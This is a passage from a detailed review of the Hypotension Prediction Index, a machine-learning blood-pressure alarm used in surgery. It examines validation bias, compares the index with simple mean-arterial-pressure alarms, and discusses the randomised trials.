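| No alarm, no hypotension | 700 | 700 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 78% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 23% | 100% |

The deletion removes every false alarm and nothing else, but in the operating room the same software would still sound 260 alarms, 200 of them false.

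Enevoldsen and Vistisen demonstrated the effect with a simulation. They generated MAP values for events and non-events from two overlapping bell curves, with a lower average for the events, so that MAP was a modest predictor. Then they removed all non-events with a MAP below 75. The AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.93, and the specificity of a MAP below 75 rose from about 70 to 100 percent, while sensitivity stayed at about 70 percent. The resulting ROC curve had the same lopsided shape as the one in the 2018 paper.

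Wijeysundera and colleagues point out that the simulation cannot prove that the index's scores are biased, because it used no real patient data and tested MAP, not the index. As indirect support from real patients, they cite *Prediction of intraoperative hypotension from the linear extrapolation of mean arterial pressure* by Jacquet-Lagrèze, Larue and colleagues (2022), who predicted hypotension by extending a straight line through two recent MAP readings. When they restricted the non-events to a MAP above 75, the method's AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.88.

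More direct evidence already existed in a master's thesis, under embargo until October 2023. In *Hypotension Prediction*, Ligtenberg (2021) tested the index itself on arterial-line recordings from 499 intensive care patients in Amsterdam. The main analysis moved forward through the recordings, checking whether hypotension occurred within 15 minutes of each 20-second reading. Ligtenberg then varied the MAP that a reading had to exceed to count as a non-event, while keeping the index's alarm threshold at 85.

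| | Non-events above 75 mmHg | Above 70 mmHg | Above 65 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 94% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | 98% | 41% | 21% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The patients, index and alarm threshold are the same in all three columns. Changing only the choice of non-events moves the positive predictive value from 21 to 98 percent, much as in the invented example.

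The figure of 21 percent may make the index look worse than it is. Many of the false alarms came from patients whose MAP stayed between 65 and 70 mmHg for a long time while the index remained above 85. An anaesthetist might count such a period as one false alarm, but Ligtenberg counted a new one every 20 seconds. The thesis therefore uses 70 mmHg as its main cut-off.

### Effects on the scores, the model and the meaning of an alarm

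The selection rule inflates the scores in any study that uses it for testing. According to Enevoldsen and Vistisen, Maheshwari's study, Frassanito's cancer-surgery study and Wijnberge's backward analysis used the 2018 paper's rule. Three more studies, including Shin's and Frassanito's caesarean study, do not state how they chose non-events, but their curves have the same lopsided shape.

The meta-analysis *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* pooled AUCs from the external validations and rated the index's predictive ability as excellent. Pooling reduces random error, but if most of the studies overestimate the AUC for the same reason, the pooled AUC will also be too high.

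The review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* explains that Hatib and colleagues also excluded hypotension caused by clinical interventions, such as clamping a blood vessel or repositioning the patient. These events are among the least predictable, so excluding them made the test easier. The exclusion is reasonable when the aim is to detect gradual changes in the body, but the resulting sensitivity does not apply to all the hypotension that an anaesthetist has to treat.

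Better testing would correct the scores but leave the model unchanged. The developers used the same rule to choose their training data, so for any sample below 75 mmHg, MAP alone gave the right answer and the other features could only make the prediction worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that training therefore gave too much weight to MAP and too little to the rest of the waveform. If so, the index would overestimate the risk in patients with a low but stable MAP. Ranucci's finding that the index overestimated risk and Ligtenberg's long runs of false alarms between 65 and 70 mmHg are consistent with this explanation. Neither finding proves it, because a model can overestimate risk for other reasons, such as training on patients with unusually frequent hypotension. To correct the weights, Edwards would have to retrain the model on a less biased sample.

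Even when researchers choose the non-events fairly, a backward analysis cannot show how often an alarm will be right, because the researchers set the ratio of events to non-events. The analysis leaves out most of the readings that appear on the monitor.

Ranucci and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 12.6 percent for an index above 85, while Hatib and colleagues reported 93.2 percent for an index above 39. A higher threshold should normally make alarms more reliable, so the gap must come largely from differences between the samples. Ranucci's figures imply that only about 5 percent of the samples preceded hypotension. If half of the samples had preceded hypotension, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of 74 percent. Enevoldsen and Vistisen warn against reading either published figure as the chance of hypotension after an alarm.

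Ligtenberg shows how much study design alone can change the results. The table gives three analyses of the same 499 patients, all with an alarm threshold of 85. The first uses the 2018 rules, the second uses Wijnberge's 20-minute windows, and the third scores every reading with the 70 mmHg cut-off.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, 5 minutes before events | 5,207 | 2 | 100% |
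| Forward, 20-minute windows | 7,628 | 1,566 | 83% |
| Forward, every reading | 21,346 | 31,050 | 41% |

The two forward analyses differ partly because the last one excludes the 30 minutes after each hypotensive episode. Pressure often falls again during that time, and these repeat falls are easy to predict. When Ligtenberg included them, the positive predictive value of the reading-by-reading analysis rose from 41 to 64 percent. Clinicians already watch a patient closely after an episode, so an alarm during that time is less informative than one with no recent episode before it.

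Enevoldsen and Vistisen propose a forward test that measures how often hypotension follows an alarm within, for example, 3 to 10 minutes, and how often an alarm precedes hypotension by the same interval. They concede that researchers would still have to decide what counts as a single prediction. For example, an index that stays above 85 for half an hour could be counted as one alarm or as 90.

### The grey zone and the makers' reply

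Hatib and colleagues argued that leaving out outcomes in the grey zone, between 65 and 75 mmHg, was not an important limitation, and that false alarms in this range might even be beneficial. A patient who ends up at 67 mmHg after an alarm has come close to hypotension. In a 2021 review, van der Ven and other Amsterdam researchers argued instead that such alarms could lead to overtreatment.

In their 2024 reply to the criticism, Davies and colleagues add that zones of uncertainty are common in medicine. One of their examples is brain natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that helps doctors diagnose heart failure. Very high and very low levels are informative, while levels in between are inconclusive.

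The comparison works poorly for a monitor. A doctor who receives an inconclusive blood result knows this and can order another test. The index gives the anaesthetist a number at every MAP, and it sounds its alarm at 70 mmHg just as it does at 90. A prediction would also be most useful between 65 and 75 mmHg, because some patients in this range are about to become hypotensive and others will remain stable.

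The bias came from restricting the MAP before the outcome, not from having a grey zone for outcomes. In an example from Wijeysundera and colleagues, a patient's MAP is 70 mmHg now and 80 mmHg in 15 minutes. The outcome is clearly normal and lies outside the grey zone. The 2018 rules still excluded this patient because they required a MAP above 75 mmHg throughout the half-hour, including the moment of prediction. Enevoldsen and Vistisen would let researchers keep a grey zone for outcomes if they placed no limit on the MAP beforehand.

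Davies and colleagues report that removing the grey zone did not significantly change the index's predictive ability. In their arterial-line data, however, specificity at five minutes was 95 percent in the backward analysis and 84 percent in the forward analysis, which had no grey zone. They accept that a forward analysis is closer to how clinicians use the index.

They reject the claim that the index learned to treat every MAP below 75 mmHg as a sign of coming hypotension. They write that the index can take any value from 7 to 98 at a MAP of exactly 75 mmHg. They do not dispute the rule for choosing non-events, and they describe it in the same terms as their critics do.

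The range of index values at a MAP of 75 mmHg rules out the most extreme version of the criticism, that the index is only MAP on a different scale. If it were, all readings at 75 mmHg would have nearly the same index value, so the waveform must contribute something. Wijeysundera's editorial goes too far in describing the index as having learned that hypotension is "the only foreseeable possibility" below 75 mmHg.

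However, the range at 75 mmHg is weak evidence of whether the index relies too heavily on MAP. A logistic regression produces a smooth curve and cannot learn an abrupt switch at 75 mmHg, so the bias would appear as a general tendency towards high values at low pressures. The range at 70 mmHg would be a better test, because 75 mmHg is the boundary between the pressures at which the training data contained only events and those at which they contained both events and non-events.

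The values 7 and 98 are also the extremes of more than four million readings, so a few unusual patients could have produced them. R² summarises the relationship better. Davies and colleagues reported an R² of 0.77, which means that MAP accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the index. The remaining quarter could reflect useful warning signs in the waveform or be mostly noise.

### Validation after 2022

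Wijeysundera and colleagues advised anaesthetists that they could reasonably keep using the index but should expect it to be less accurate than the first studies had suggested, mainly because of more false alarms. Edwards had paid Wijeysundera to serve on an advisory panel. In their editorial, Wijeysundera and colleagues called for new validation studies that include patients at every MAP, whatever happens to them afterwards, and that test the concurrent MAP as a predictor alongside the index. If the index did worse in such studies, they argued, its developers could look for the waveform features that most improve prediction beyond MAP alone and build a better version.

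Some researchers continued to use the old rule. Sarhadi, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Hypotension prediction index*, compared the arterial line with the finger cuff in 36 surgical patients at the University of California, Davis. Each patient had both devices on the same hand, connected to separate monitors. The AUC was 0.88 for the arterial line and 0.86 for the cuff five minutes before hypotension, and 0.80 and 0.76 ten minutes before. The researchers concluded that the two sources performed comparably. One of the five authors worked for Edwards.

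They had again required non-events to have a MAP above 75 mmHg. With that rule, any number that roughly follows MAP will separate events from non-events fairly well, so two devices can have similar AUCs even when their readings often disagree, as they did here. The cuff's index averaged 8.4 points higher than the line's, and the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95 percent of the differences, ran from 36 points lower to 53 points higher. The researchers attribute some of this disagreement to timing, because the index can change quickly and one monitor may respond slightly before the other. *A comparison between invasive and noninvasive measurement of the Hypotension Prediction Index* (Rellum, Kho and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study in Amsterdam, also found similar AUCs for the two sources.

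For an anaesthetist, it matters more whether the two devices sound their alarms at the same time. Sarhadi and colleagues report that the devices agreed on whether the index had reached 85, the alarm level, in 86 percent of readings. However, most readings were below 85 on both devices, and the published figures imply that a cuff that never sounded an alarm would have agreed with the line about 81 percent of the time. When the cuff's index was 85 or higher, the line's index was below 85 in 39 percent of cases.

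## Comparisons of the index with the blood pressure reading itself

Anyone who uses the index already has the mean arterial pressure (MAP) on the monitor and can set an alarm for when MAP drops below a chosen level. As a predictor, the index is worth adding only if its warnings come earlier or are right more often than the alarm's. Only one of the eight early validation studies made this comparison, and an erratum later withdrew that study's main conclusion.

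### The 2020 comparison and its erratum

In *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index*, Davies, Vistisen and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from 255 patients with arterial lines in York and Groningen. The patients had major abdominal or vascular surgery, or heart bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine. The recordings contained 292,025 readings and 2,292 hypotensive events. The researchers calculated AUCs for the index, the concurrent MAP and the change in MAP over the previous three minutes.

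| Time before hypotension | Index | Concurrent MAP | Change in MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.926 | 0.807 | 0.549 |
| 10 minutes | 0.895 | 0.754 | 0.515 |
| 15 minutes | 0.879 | 0.722 | 0.516 |

They concluded that the index predicted hypotension better than MAP and every other measurement they tested. Edwards Lifesciences (2020) went further in a summary of the study and stated that prediction was "not possible with other commonly measured hemodynamic variables". That was wrong even on the study's own figures, because an AUC of 0.807 is far above chance.

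Davies and colleagues also reported that hypotension followed 74 percent of index readings between 80 and 89. However, their table shows that hypotension followed 54 percent of all readings below 100, so an alarm that sounded at every one of those readings would have been right more than half the time.

The erratum came later. In *CON: The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (2024), the critical half of a pro and con exchange, the Aarhus researchers Vistisen and Enevoldsen describe the erratum as retracting the study's primary conclusion. Vistisen had helped to design the 2020 study and analyse its data.

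The original paper contains a clue to what may have gone wrong. Davies and colleagues tested the change in MAP separately among readings between 65 and 75 mmHg, which they could do only if some of their non-events had a MAP in that range. The 2018 selection rule did not allow such non-events. If they scored MAP against them but scored the index under the 2018 rule, the index had a much easier test than MAP.

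A mismatch of this kind could produce a gap as large as the 0.12 difference in AUC between the index and MAP in the 2020 study. When Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues restricted non-events to a MAP above 75 mmHg, the AUC of their own method rose by 0.19. This explanation is a conjecture, but later results leave little doubt that the gap was an artefact.

Vistisen and Enevoldsen argue that the index, whether it is revalidated or rebuilt, should have to add something useful to a free MAP alarm set between 70 and 75 mmHg.

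### The makers' re-analysis

Davies and colleagues returned to the comparison in their 2024 reply to the critics. They pooled recordings from 2,022 patients in earlier studies, apparently including the 2020 one. Of the patients, 83 percent were having surgery and the rest were in intensive care. The data contained more than four million readings and 24,654 hypotensive events. In the forward analysis, they took each reading outside a hypotensive event and checked whether hypotension began within the next 5, 10 or 15 minutes.

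| Window after the reading | AUC, index | AUC, MAP | Sensitivity and specificity, index | Sensitivity and specificity, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.923 | 0.932 | 87% and 84% | 86% and 86% |
| 10 minutes | 0.923 | 0.929 | 88% and 83% | 87% and 85% |
| 15 minutes | 0.926 | 0.932 | 87% and 84% | 88% and 84% |

MAP scored slightly higher than the index in all three windows. The 95 percent confidence intervals at five minutes overlap (0.912 to 0.933 for the index, 0.920 to 0.940 for MAP), so the data do not establish that MAP is the better predictor, but they make it unlikely that the index is better by a margin that would matter to a patient. Five of the authors were Edwards employees by the time the paper appeared, and the company paid the publication charge, so bias against the index is unlikely to explain the result. In their abstract, the authors report the MAP figures but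 conclude only that the index's usefulness is high.

The AUCs hardly change between 5 and 15 minutes, although hypotension should be harder to predict further ahead. The counting rules explain this. Each window starts at the reading itself, so a MAP of 66 mmHg one minute before hypotension counts as a successful prediction in all three windows. A miss counted only if the method gave no warning at least two minutes before the event, so a reassuring value 14 minutes ahead was not a miss if a warning followed in time. These rules inflate every AUC, but the researchers applied them to both the index and MAP.

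### The makers' case for the index

Davies and colleagues accept that MAP has a high AUC but give several reasons to prefer the index. They argue that the high AUC is statistically inevitable, because any measurement that changes gradually will predict its own future. In their data, current heart rate predicted a heart rate below 60 beats per minute within ten minutes with an AUC of 0.973, and current stroke volume predicted a stroke volume below 60 millilitres with an AUC of 0.924. A falling MAP has to pass through 70 and 67 mmHg before it drops below 65, so low readings come before hypotension.

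This explains why MAP predicts well, but it does not make the predictions less useful to an anaesthetist, who wants to know whether pressure will soon be low. Much of the index's own AUC comes from the same continuity, because MAP accounts for 77 percent of the variation in the index.

The makers also point to the wide range of index values at a given MAP. That variation helps only if it separates patients who are about to become hypotensive from those who are not. If it did this to any great extent, the index would have a higher AUC than MAP. The 77 percent may understate how closely the index and MAP move together. Davies and colleagues describe the relationship as non-linear, and if they fitted a straight line, some of the remaining 23 percent comes from the curvature of the relationship.

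They also report a net reclassification improvement, a measure of how much better one method sorts cases than another. When each method either sounds an alarm or does not, and events and non-events count equally, the calculation is simple:

net reclassification improvement = change in sensitivity + change in specificity

The researchers found an improvement of 7.6 percent for the index over MAP. When they gave non-events ten times the weight, the improvement rose to 45 percent. If the weighting multiplied the change in specificity by ten, gains of about 3.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 4.2 in specificity would produce both results, and the larger figure would be due more to the weighting than to the index's performance.

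The result also depends on the alarm thresholds. At the thresholds used for the five-minute results above, sensitivity and specificity add up to 171 for the index and 172 for MAP, so the 7.6 percent must come from a different pair of thresholds. Either method can score higher depending on the pair chosen, so the AUC, which covers every threshold, is the better measure here.

Their most practical objection concerns false alarms. The best MAP threshold for predicting hypotension in their data was 72 mmHg, but only 18 percent of the 72 mmHg readings in the 1,210 patients with arterial lines were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. Anaesthetists who treated every such reading would treat 82 percent of them needlessly, and higher doses of vasopressors are associated with worse outcomes.

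The 18 percent figure covers only readings of exactly 72 mmHg, the highest pressure that would set off the alarm. An alarm at that threshold would also sound at 69 and 66 mmHg, when hypotension is more likely, so more than 18 percent of its warnings would be correct. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to count how often hypotension followed the lowest index values that set off the index's alarm.

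The nearest available figure comes from the supplement to the re-analysis. According to Mukkamala and colleagues, the index's positive predictive value near its alarm threshold of 85 was below 30 percent for hypotension within five minutes. This figure is not directly comparable with the 18 percent, because a 15-minute window would raise it. By a five-minute standard, however, more than 70 percent of index readings near the threshold would also have prompted needless treatment.

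The 18 percent is a positive predictive value, a measure of performance that Davies and colleagues reject elsewhere in the paper because it is low whenever hypotension is rare. They also correctly point out that clinicians consider the trend in MAP before treating, but clinicians can do the same when the index triggers an alarm.

### Alarms compared in the same patients

Two smaller studies compared the index's alarm with an alarm based on mean arterial pressure (MAP). Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension during Noncardiac Surgery*, studied 100 patients having moderate- to high-risk operations. An alarm set at a MAP of 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97 percent of the time.

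As in the comparison of arterial lines with finger cuffs, some of this agreement comes from times when both alarms are silent. In a hypothetical operation, each alarm is on for 15 percent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree about 75 percent of the time. With 97 percent agreement, both would be on for 13.5 percent of the operation and only one for 3 percent. The index and the MAP alarm would then be on together for more than four-fifths of the time that either was on.

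Mulder and colleagues found that the index and mean arterial pressure (MAP) predicted hypotension within five minutes with nearly the same accuracy. The AUC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for MAP. The positive predictive value was 31.9 percent for the index's alarm and 32.9 percent for an alarm at a MAP of 72 mmHg. They concluded that a MAP alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg could replace the algorithm.

In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of the index. They used recordings from 91 patients in Amsterdam, with 448 hypotensive events. They obtained the index values afterwards, so no anaesthetist had seen them. They measured how much warning each alarm gave, how often it was right and how many events it missed, rather than AUCs.

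The comparison included both the index's instant alarm and its warning window, which appeared only after the index had stayed at 85 or above for 40 seconds. The MAP alarms sounded as soon as a single 20-second reading fell below the threshold. An alarm counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

| Alarm | Average warning | Positive predictive value | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
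| Index, warning window | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index, instant alarm | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 70 mmHg | 1.8 minutes | 32% | 1.4% |
| MAP below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75 mmHg | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

The low rates of missed events are to be expected, because pressure normally has to pass through 75, 72 and 70 mmHg on its way to 65, so almost any alarm in that range will sound before the event. The alarms differ more in warning time, but any of them would have given an anaesthetist only two to four minutes on average. The index's warning came only 35 seconds earlier than an alarm at 70 mmHg, and 20 seconds later than one at 75 mmHg.

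The warning window's advantage was that 56 percent of its warnings were correct, about twice the share for an alarm at 72 mmHg. Rellum and colleagues therefore prefer it to the MAP alarms that clinicians can use today. The instant alarm did not have this advantage, which agrees with Mulder's results.

The 40-second wait explains the apparent disagreement between the two studies. When MAP hovers around 72 mmHg, it crosses the threshold repeatedly, and each brief dip adds a false alarm. The warning window filters out brief rises in the index, while the MAP alarms in the table respond to every dip. When the researchers required MAP to stay below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds, its positive predictive value rose from 27 to 50 percent. Its warning time no longer differed from that of the index's window, and only 0.5 percent of events went unpredicted.

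Most of the window's advantage therefore came from waiting for a second reading, which requires no waveform analysis. The remaining gap of about five percentage points (56 against 50 percent) could reflect a small contribution from the waveform or just a smoother signal.

The published confidence intervals are implausibly narrow, so they cannot settle this. Rellum and colleagues give the 56 percent an interval less than half a percentage point wide, from only 91 patients. The 2020 comparison by Davies and colleagues, with 255 patients, puts the index's AUC between 0.925 and 0.926. The 2024 re-analysis had eight times as many patients, which should have narrowed the interval, but its interval was about 20 times as wide. Readings from the same patient resemble each other, and an interval that does not fully allow for this will be too narrow. The one-point difference in Mulder's positive predictive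 values does not favour either alarm.

Rellum and colleagues note that current monitors would need new settings to delay a MAP alarm by 40 seconds, and they want trials of such an alarm before clinicians rely on it. They add that the index expresses urgency on a scale, which a simple alarm cannot do. These are reasons for caution about replacing the index immediately, but they are not evidence that it predicts hypotension better than MAP does.

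Their description of ordinary monitoring also weakens one of the makers' arguments. Davies and colleagues observe that hypotension remains common even though clinicians have always had MAP on the screen. But the usual MAP alarm sounds at about 65 mmHg, when the patient is already hypotensive or nearly so. Experience with that setting is little evidence of what an alarm at 72 mmHg would achieve.

### Extending the trend in a straight line

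A single MAP reading ignores the direction of travel. A patient at 72 mmHg whose pressure is falling quickly seems in more danger than one who has been at 72 mmHg for an hour. The linear extrapolation proposed by Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues in 2022 tries to capture this by assuming that the latest change will repeat itself:

predicted MAP = 2 × current MAP − earlier MAP

If MAP was 78 mmHg five minutes ago and is 71 mmHg now, the predicted MAP in five minutes is 2 × 71 − 78 = 64 mmHg, and the alarm sounds. In a study of high-risk surgery, this method predicted hypotension better than the change in MAP alone, but the study did not compare it with the index.

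Later comparisons found that extrapolating the MAP did not help. In the study by Mulder and colleagues, extrapolation had an AUC of 0.85, below the 0.88 for the current MAP. The change in MAP had an AUC of only 0.66, because it ignores the starting pressure. Extrapolation did much worse in the study by Rellum and colleagues, where it missed 96 percent of events at five minutes ahead and more than half at one minute ahead.

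The weakness arises because the formula doubles the current reading, and with it any momentary fluctuation. If the current MAP in the example were 74 mmHg instead of 71, the prediction would rise from 64 to 70 mmHg and the alarm would not sound. If the two readings fluctuate independently by the same typical amount, the prediction fluctuates √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, times as much as either reading. MAP often rises slightly just before it falls below 65 mmHg, and a small rise is enough to prevent the alarm.

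The two studies' results differ so much because they tested the method differently. An AUC covers every possible alarm level, so extrapolated values can rank patients fairly well even if few of those values fall below 65 mmHg. Rellum and colleagues sounded the alarm only when the predicted value was below 65 mmHg and required it to stay on until hypotension began, which rarely happens when the prediction fluctuates.

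### Information beyond the current pressure

Other formulas may still work better than the one that failed. In their review, Mukkamala and colleagues looked for predictors that improve on the current MAP. One study raised the AUC by about 10 percent by adding recent averages of MAP and its variability. Heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen mostly did not help. Two studies suggested that using the shape of the pressure wave as well as the pressures themselves improves prediction modestly, but few researchers have tested this.

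The winners of the 2009 PhysioNet Challenge predicted hypotension with sensitivity and specificity of about 80 percent using little more than the latest MAP values. Mukkamala and colleagues also point out that Edwards uses the same 23 features for arterial lines and finger cuffs, although the pressure wave has a very different shape in the wrist and the finger. If the index depended heavily on fine details of that shape, it should need different features for each. Its similar performance on both suggests that it relies mainly on MAP, which the two waves have in common.

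Their review also describes a way to improve a MAP alarm without using a waveform. The risk of hypotension within five minutes falls steeply as the current MAP rises from 65 to 100 mmHg, but falls more slowly in patients who are older, sicker or male, or who are having emergency surgery. The alarm could be set at a higher MAP for these patients.

Several models from 2025 and 2026 add other kinds of information. Nagaraj, Chindula and Das (2026), in *Pharmacokinetic State Space Models for Unbiased Prediction of Haemodynamic Collapse*, tested whether information about anaesthetic drugs improves prediction. They used VitalDB, a public database of operations at Seoul National University Hospital. Their model used 30 minutes of data to predict whether hypotension would occur in a ten-minute window that began five minutes later. They discarded every case in which MAP fell below 65 mmHg during the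 five-minute gap, so that predicting a fall already under way would not count as a success.

With MAP, heart rate and basic patient details, the AUC was 0.707. Adding the estimated concentrations of propofol, which keeps the patient unconscious, and remifentanil, a strong painkiller, raised it to 0.736. Drugs take time to act, so their concentrations can help predict a fall in pressure before it appears in the pressure wave. The gain was small, and 88 percent of the model's alarms were false, and they came about 21 times per hour of surgery.

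The gap rule excluded 13,298 of the 19,394 test cases that ended in hypotension (69 percent), because pressure was already low at some point in the five minutes before the prediction period. The usual test keeps such cases, which makes it easier. The AUCs of about 0.9 for the index and for MAP come from data that include many such cases, in which a warning adds little to what the anaesthetist can already see. The models differ too much to compare their AUCs directly, but it would be useful to test the index with a similar gap.

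Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, used the same database to predict how much hypotension would occur in the next 15 minutes, combining its depth and duration. Zhao works for GE Healthcare, which makes patient monitors. Each forecasting model's score is its average penalty, so lower is better, and underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates. A model that used only the latest MAP scored 2.54. Adding the previous 30 minutes of MAP, along with age and sex, lowered the score by about 13 percent, to 2.20.

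Better forecasts did not produce good alarms. When Zhao limited false alarms to about one every four hours, the best version caught 96 of 589 episodes (16 percent), and 14 percent of its alarms were correct. The test was stricter than most, because MAP had to be normal for five minutes before an episode and a continuous alarm could count as predicting only one. The results still suggest that the history of MAP contains some information that a single reading lacks, though perhaps too little to change what an anaesthetist does.

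In *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025) predicted when clinicians in intensive care would start drugs that support blood pressure or the heart. A model using two hours of MAP readings, patient details and current treatments had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.686 for the latest MAP alone. The larger gain makes sense because a clinician's decision to treat depends on much more than blood pressure. Koebe and colleagues also cite Tschoellitsch and colleagues (2025) for the concern that the index's good results come largely from the current MAP.

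None of these three models used the waveform, so their results do not rule out useful information in it. They do show that trends and drug levels can add something to MAP, which makes it more surprising that the index, with 23 features chosen from 2.6 million candidates, does not clearly predict hypotension better than MAP. According to Nagaraj and colleagues, reported AUCs for models that use the raw waveform lie between 0.90 and 0.94. Those figures do not by themselves show that the waveform adds value, because MAP alone reached 0.93 in the makers' data.

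Results from one hospital may also not hold at another. Zhao argues for judging any reported accuracy together with the patients it came from, citing a 2026 evaluation in which Chaari and colleagues tested deep-learning and MAP-based methods across centres.

### How treatment distorts the comparison

In all of these studies, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm when treatment prevents the fall in pressure, and better statistics cannot fully solve this problem.

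Suppose an alarm sounds for 100 patients, 60 of whom would become hypotensive without treatment. The anaesthetist treats 50 patients, including 40 of those 60, and the treatment always works. Hypotension then follows only 20 of the 100 alarms, so the positive predictive value appears to be 20 percent instead of 60 percent. If the researchers exclude the 50 treated patients, 20 of the remaining 50 become hypotensive, which gives a value of 40 percent. This is still too low because the anaesthetist treated the patients most likely to become hypotensive.

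Early treatment is common, at least in intensive care. In the data of Koebe and colleagues, the median last MAP reading before drug treatment was 67 mmHg, so in at least half of the cases the last recorded pressure was still above the usual threshold for hypotension. A prediction study would have counted some of those patients as non-events because the drugs prevented hypotension.

Treatment can also favour one predictor over the other. Anaesthetists always see the MAP but see the index only in some studies. When the index is hidden, they may treat a patient with a low MAP and a low index, and if the treatment prevents hypotension, the MAP alarm is counted as false. A patient with a high index and a normal MAP is not given this treatment, so any fall in pressure that follows counts as a success for the index. The Amsterdam comparison, in which clinicians could not see the index, may therefore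 have slightly favoured the index.

When anaesthetists can see the index, the bias may be in the opposite direction, because they can treat patients in response to its alarms before MAP becomes low. Mulder and colleagues used the index alongside routine monitoring, and some clinicians in the makers' pooled studies had access to it. Davies and colleagues argue that such treatment makes the index look worse than it is. This is plausible, but treatment can affect the comparison with MAP only where the two predictors disagree, and in Mulder's patients their alarms disagreed only 3 percent of the time.

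Davies et al. and Rellum et al. inferred treatment from sudden rises in MAP, as in the earlier forward studies. A slow infusion, extra fluid or lighter anaesthesia may prevent hypotension without causing a sudden rise, in which case a correct alarm is counted as false.

Davies and colleagues repeated their analysis with a 10 mmHg change in MAP as the sign of treatment, and again with no correction for treatment, and the results were similar. The choice of rule therefore matters little, but treatment may still have affected the results, because none of these analyses can show what would have happened to the treated patients without it.

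The same problem affected the training of the index. Hatib and colleagues trained the model on patients whose clinicians were trying to prevent hypotension. The events in the training data were the falls in blood pressure that those clinicians had failed to prevent, and many of the falls they did prevent were either counted as non-events or left out. An algorithm trained this way estimates the chance of hypotension under usual treatment, and that chance changes once clinicians begin to respond to its alarms.

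Davies and colleagues call for recordings in which staff have noted every treatment. Researchers could then identify treated patients reliably, but, as Zhao points out, they cannot tell from past recordings how pressure would have behaved without treatment or whether responding to a new alarm would help. Researchers would have to assign patients at random to the index's alarm or a MAP alarm at 72 mmHg to find out whether the index's alarm leads to better care.

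## Randomised trials on reducing hypotension

An alarm that predicts no better than a plain blood pressure threshold could still help patients if it led anaesthetists to treat them sooner. Two randomised trials published in 2020 compared how much hypotension patients had with and without the index, and only one showed a reduction.

### HYPE and the Maheshwari trial

Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020) reported the HYPE trial, run at one Amsterdam hospital, in *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*. They assigned 68 adults having planned non-cardiac surgery to the index or to standard care, and 60 completed the trial. All the patients had an arterial line, and anaesthetists in both groups aimed for a MAP of at least 65 mmHg. Anaesthetists in the index group also had the index alarm, set at 85, and a written protocol for finding and treating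 the cause of the predicted fall in pressure. According to the trial protocol, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, the same monitor ran under a cover in the control group.

Operations lasted a median of 256 minutes. Patients in the index group spent a median of 8.0 minutes in hypotension, compared with 32.7 minutes in the control group. The median time-weighted average was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it. The researchers reported a difference in duration of 16.7 minutes (95 percent confidence interval 7.7 to 31.0), although the medians differ by 24.7 minutes. They probably compared every index patient with every control patient and took the median of all the differences, a common method for skewed data. The interval is wide because the trial was small, but even its lower end is a clear reduction.

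An American trial by Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, three times as large, found no difference. NICE describes it as a pilot trial of 214 adults having moderate- or high-risk surgery with an arterial line. The monitor recorded the index in both groups, but only anaesthetists in the index group could see it. They gave no treatment after more than half of the alerts, and the median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.14 mmHg in each group. Maheshwari had also led one of the early validation studies, and Edwards funded both trials.

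The American patients were much sicker. In a meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, Felippe, Pinho and colleagues (2025) report how each trial's patients were classed on the ASA scale, which anaesthetists use to grade general health. About 97 percent of the American patients were in class III or IV (severe disease), compared with 13 percent in HYPE. One would normally expect sicker patients to have more hypotension, but the American control group had only a third as much as the Amsterdam one.

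### Why the results differ

Supporters of the index attribute the American result to ignored alarms. The Amsterdam investigators called "poor protocol compliance" the most likely cause when they registered a follow-up trial, *Does HPI with diagnostic guidance affect severity of hypotension*, in the Dutch medical research register Onderzoek met Mensen. Edwards told NICE that the design of the treatment protocol was responsible. Both can cite a further analysis by Maheshwari's group, in which hypotension was 57 percent lower when clinicians intervened after an alert.

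Randomisation does not protect that analysis from bias. Patients were randomly assigned to have the index or not, but the anaesthetists chose which alarms to act on, and those alarms may have differed from the rest.

Suppose treatment has no effect. Of 200 alarms, 100 sound while pressure is still stable, and hypotension follows 20 percent of these. The other 100 sound when pressure is already dropping fast, and hypotension follows 60 percent of these. Anaesthetists have time to give treatment after 80 alarms in the first group but only 20 in the second. Hypotension then follows 28 of the 100 treated alarms and 52 of the 100 untreated ones, so treatment appears to reduce hypotension by 46 percent.

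The opposite bias can make a useful treatment look less effective than it is. If anaesthetists respond mainly to alarms in the patients who worry them most, hypotension will follow treated alarms more often than untreated ones. Without randomisation, nobody can tell which bias was larger.

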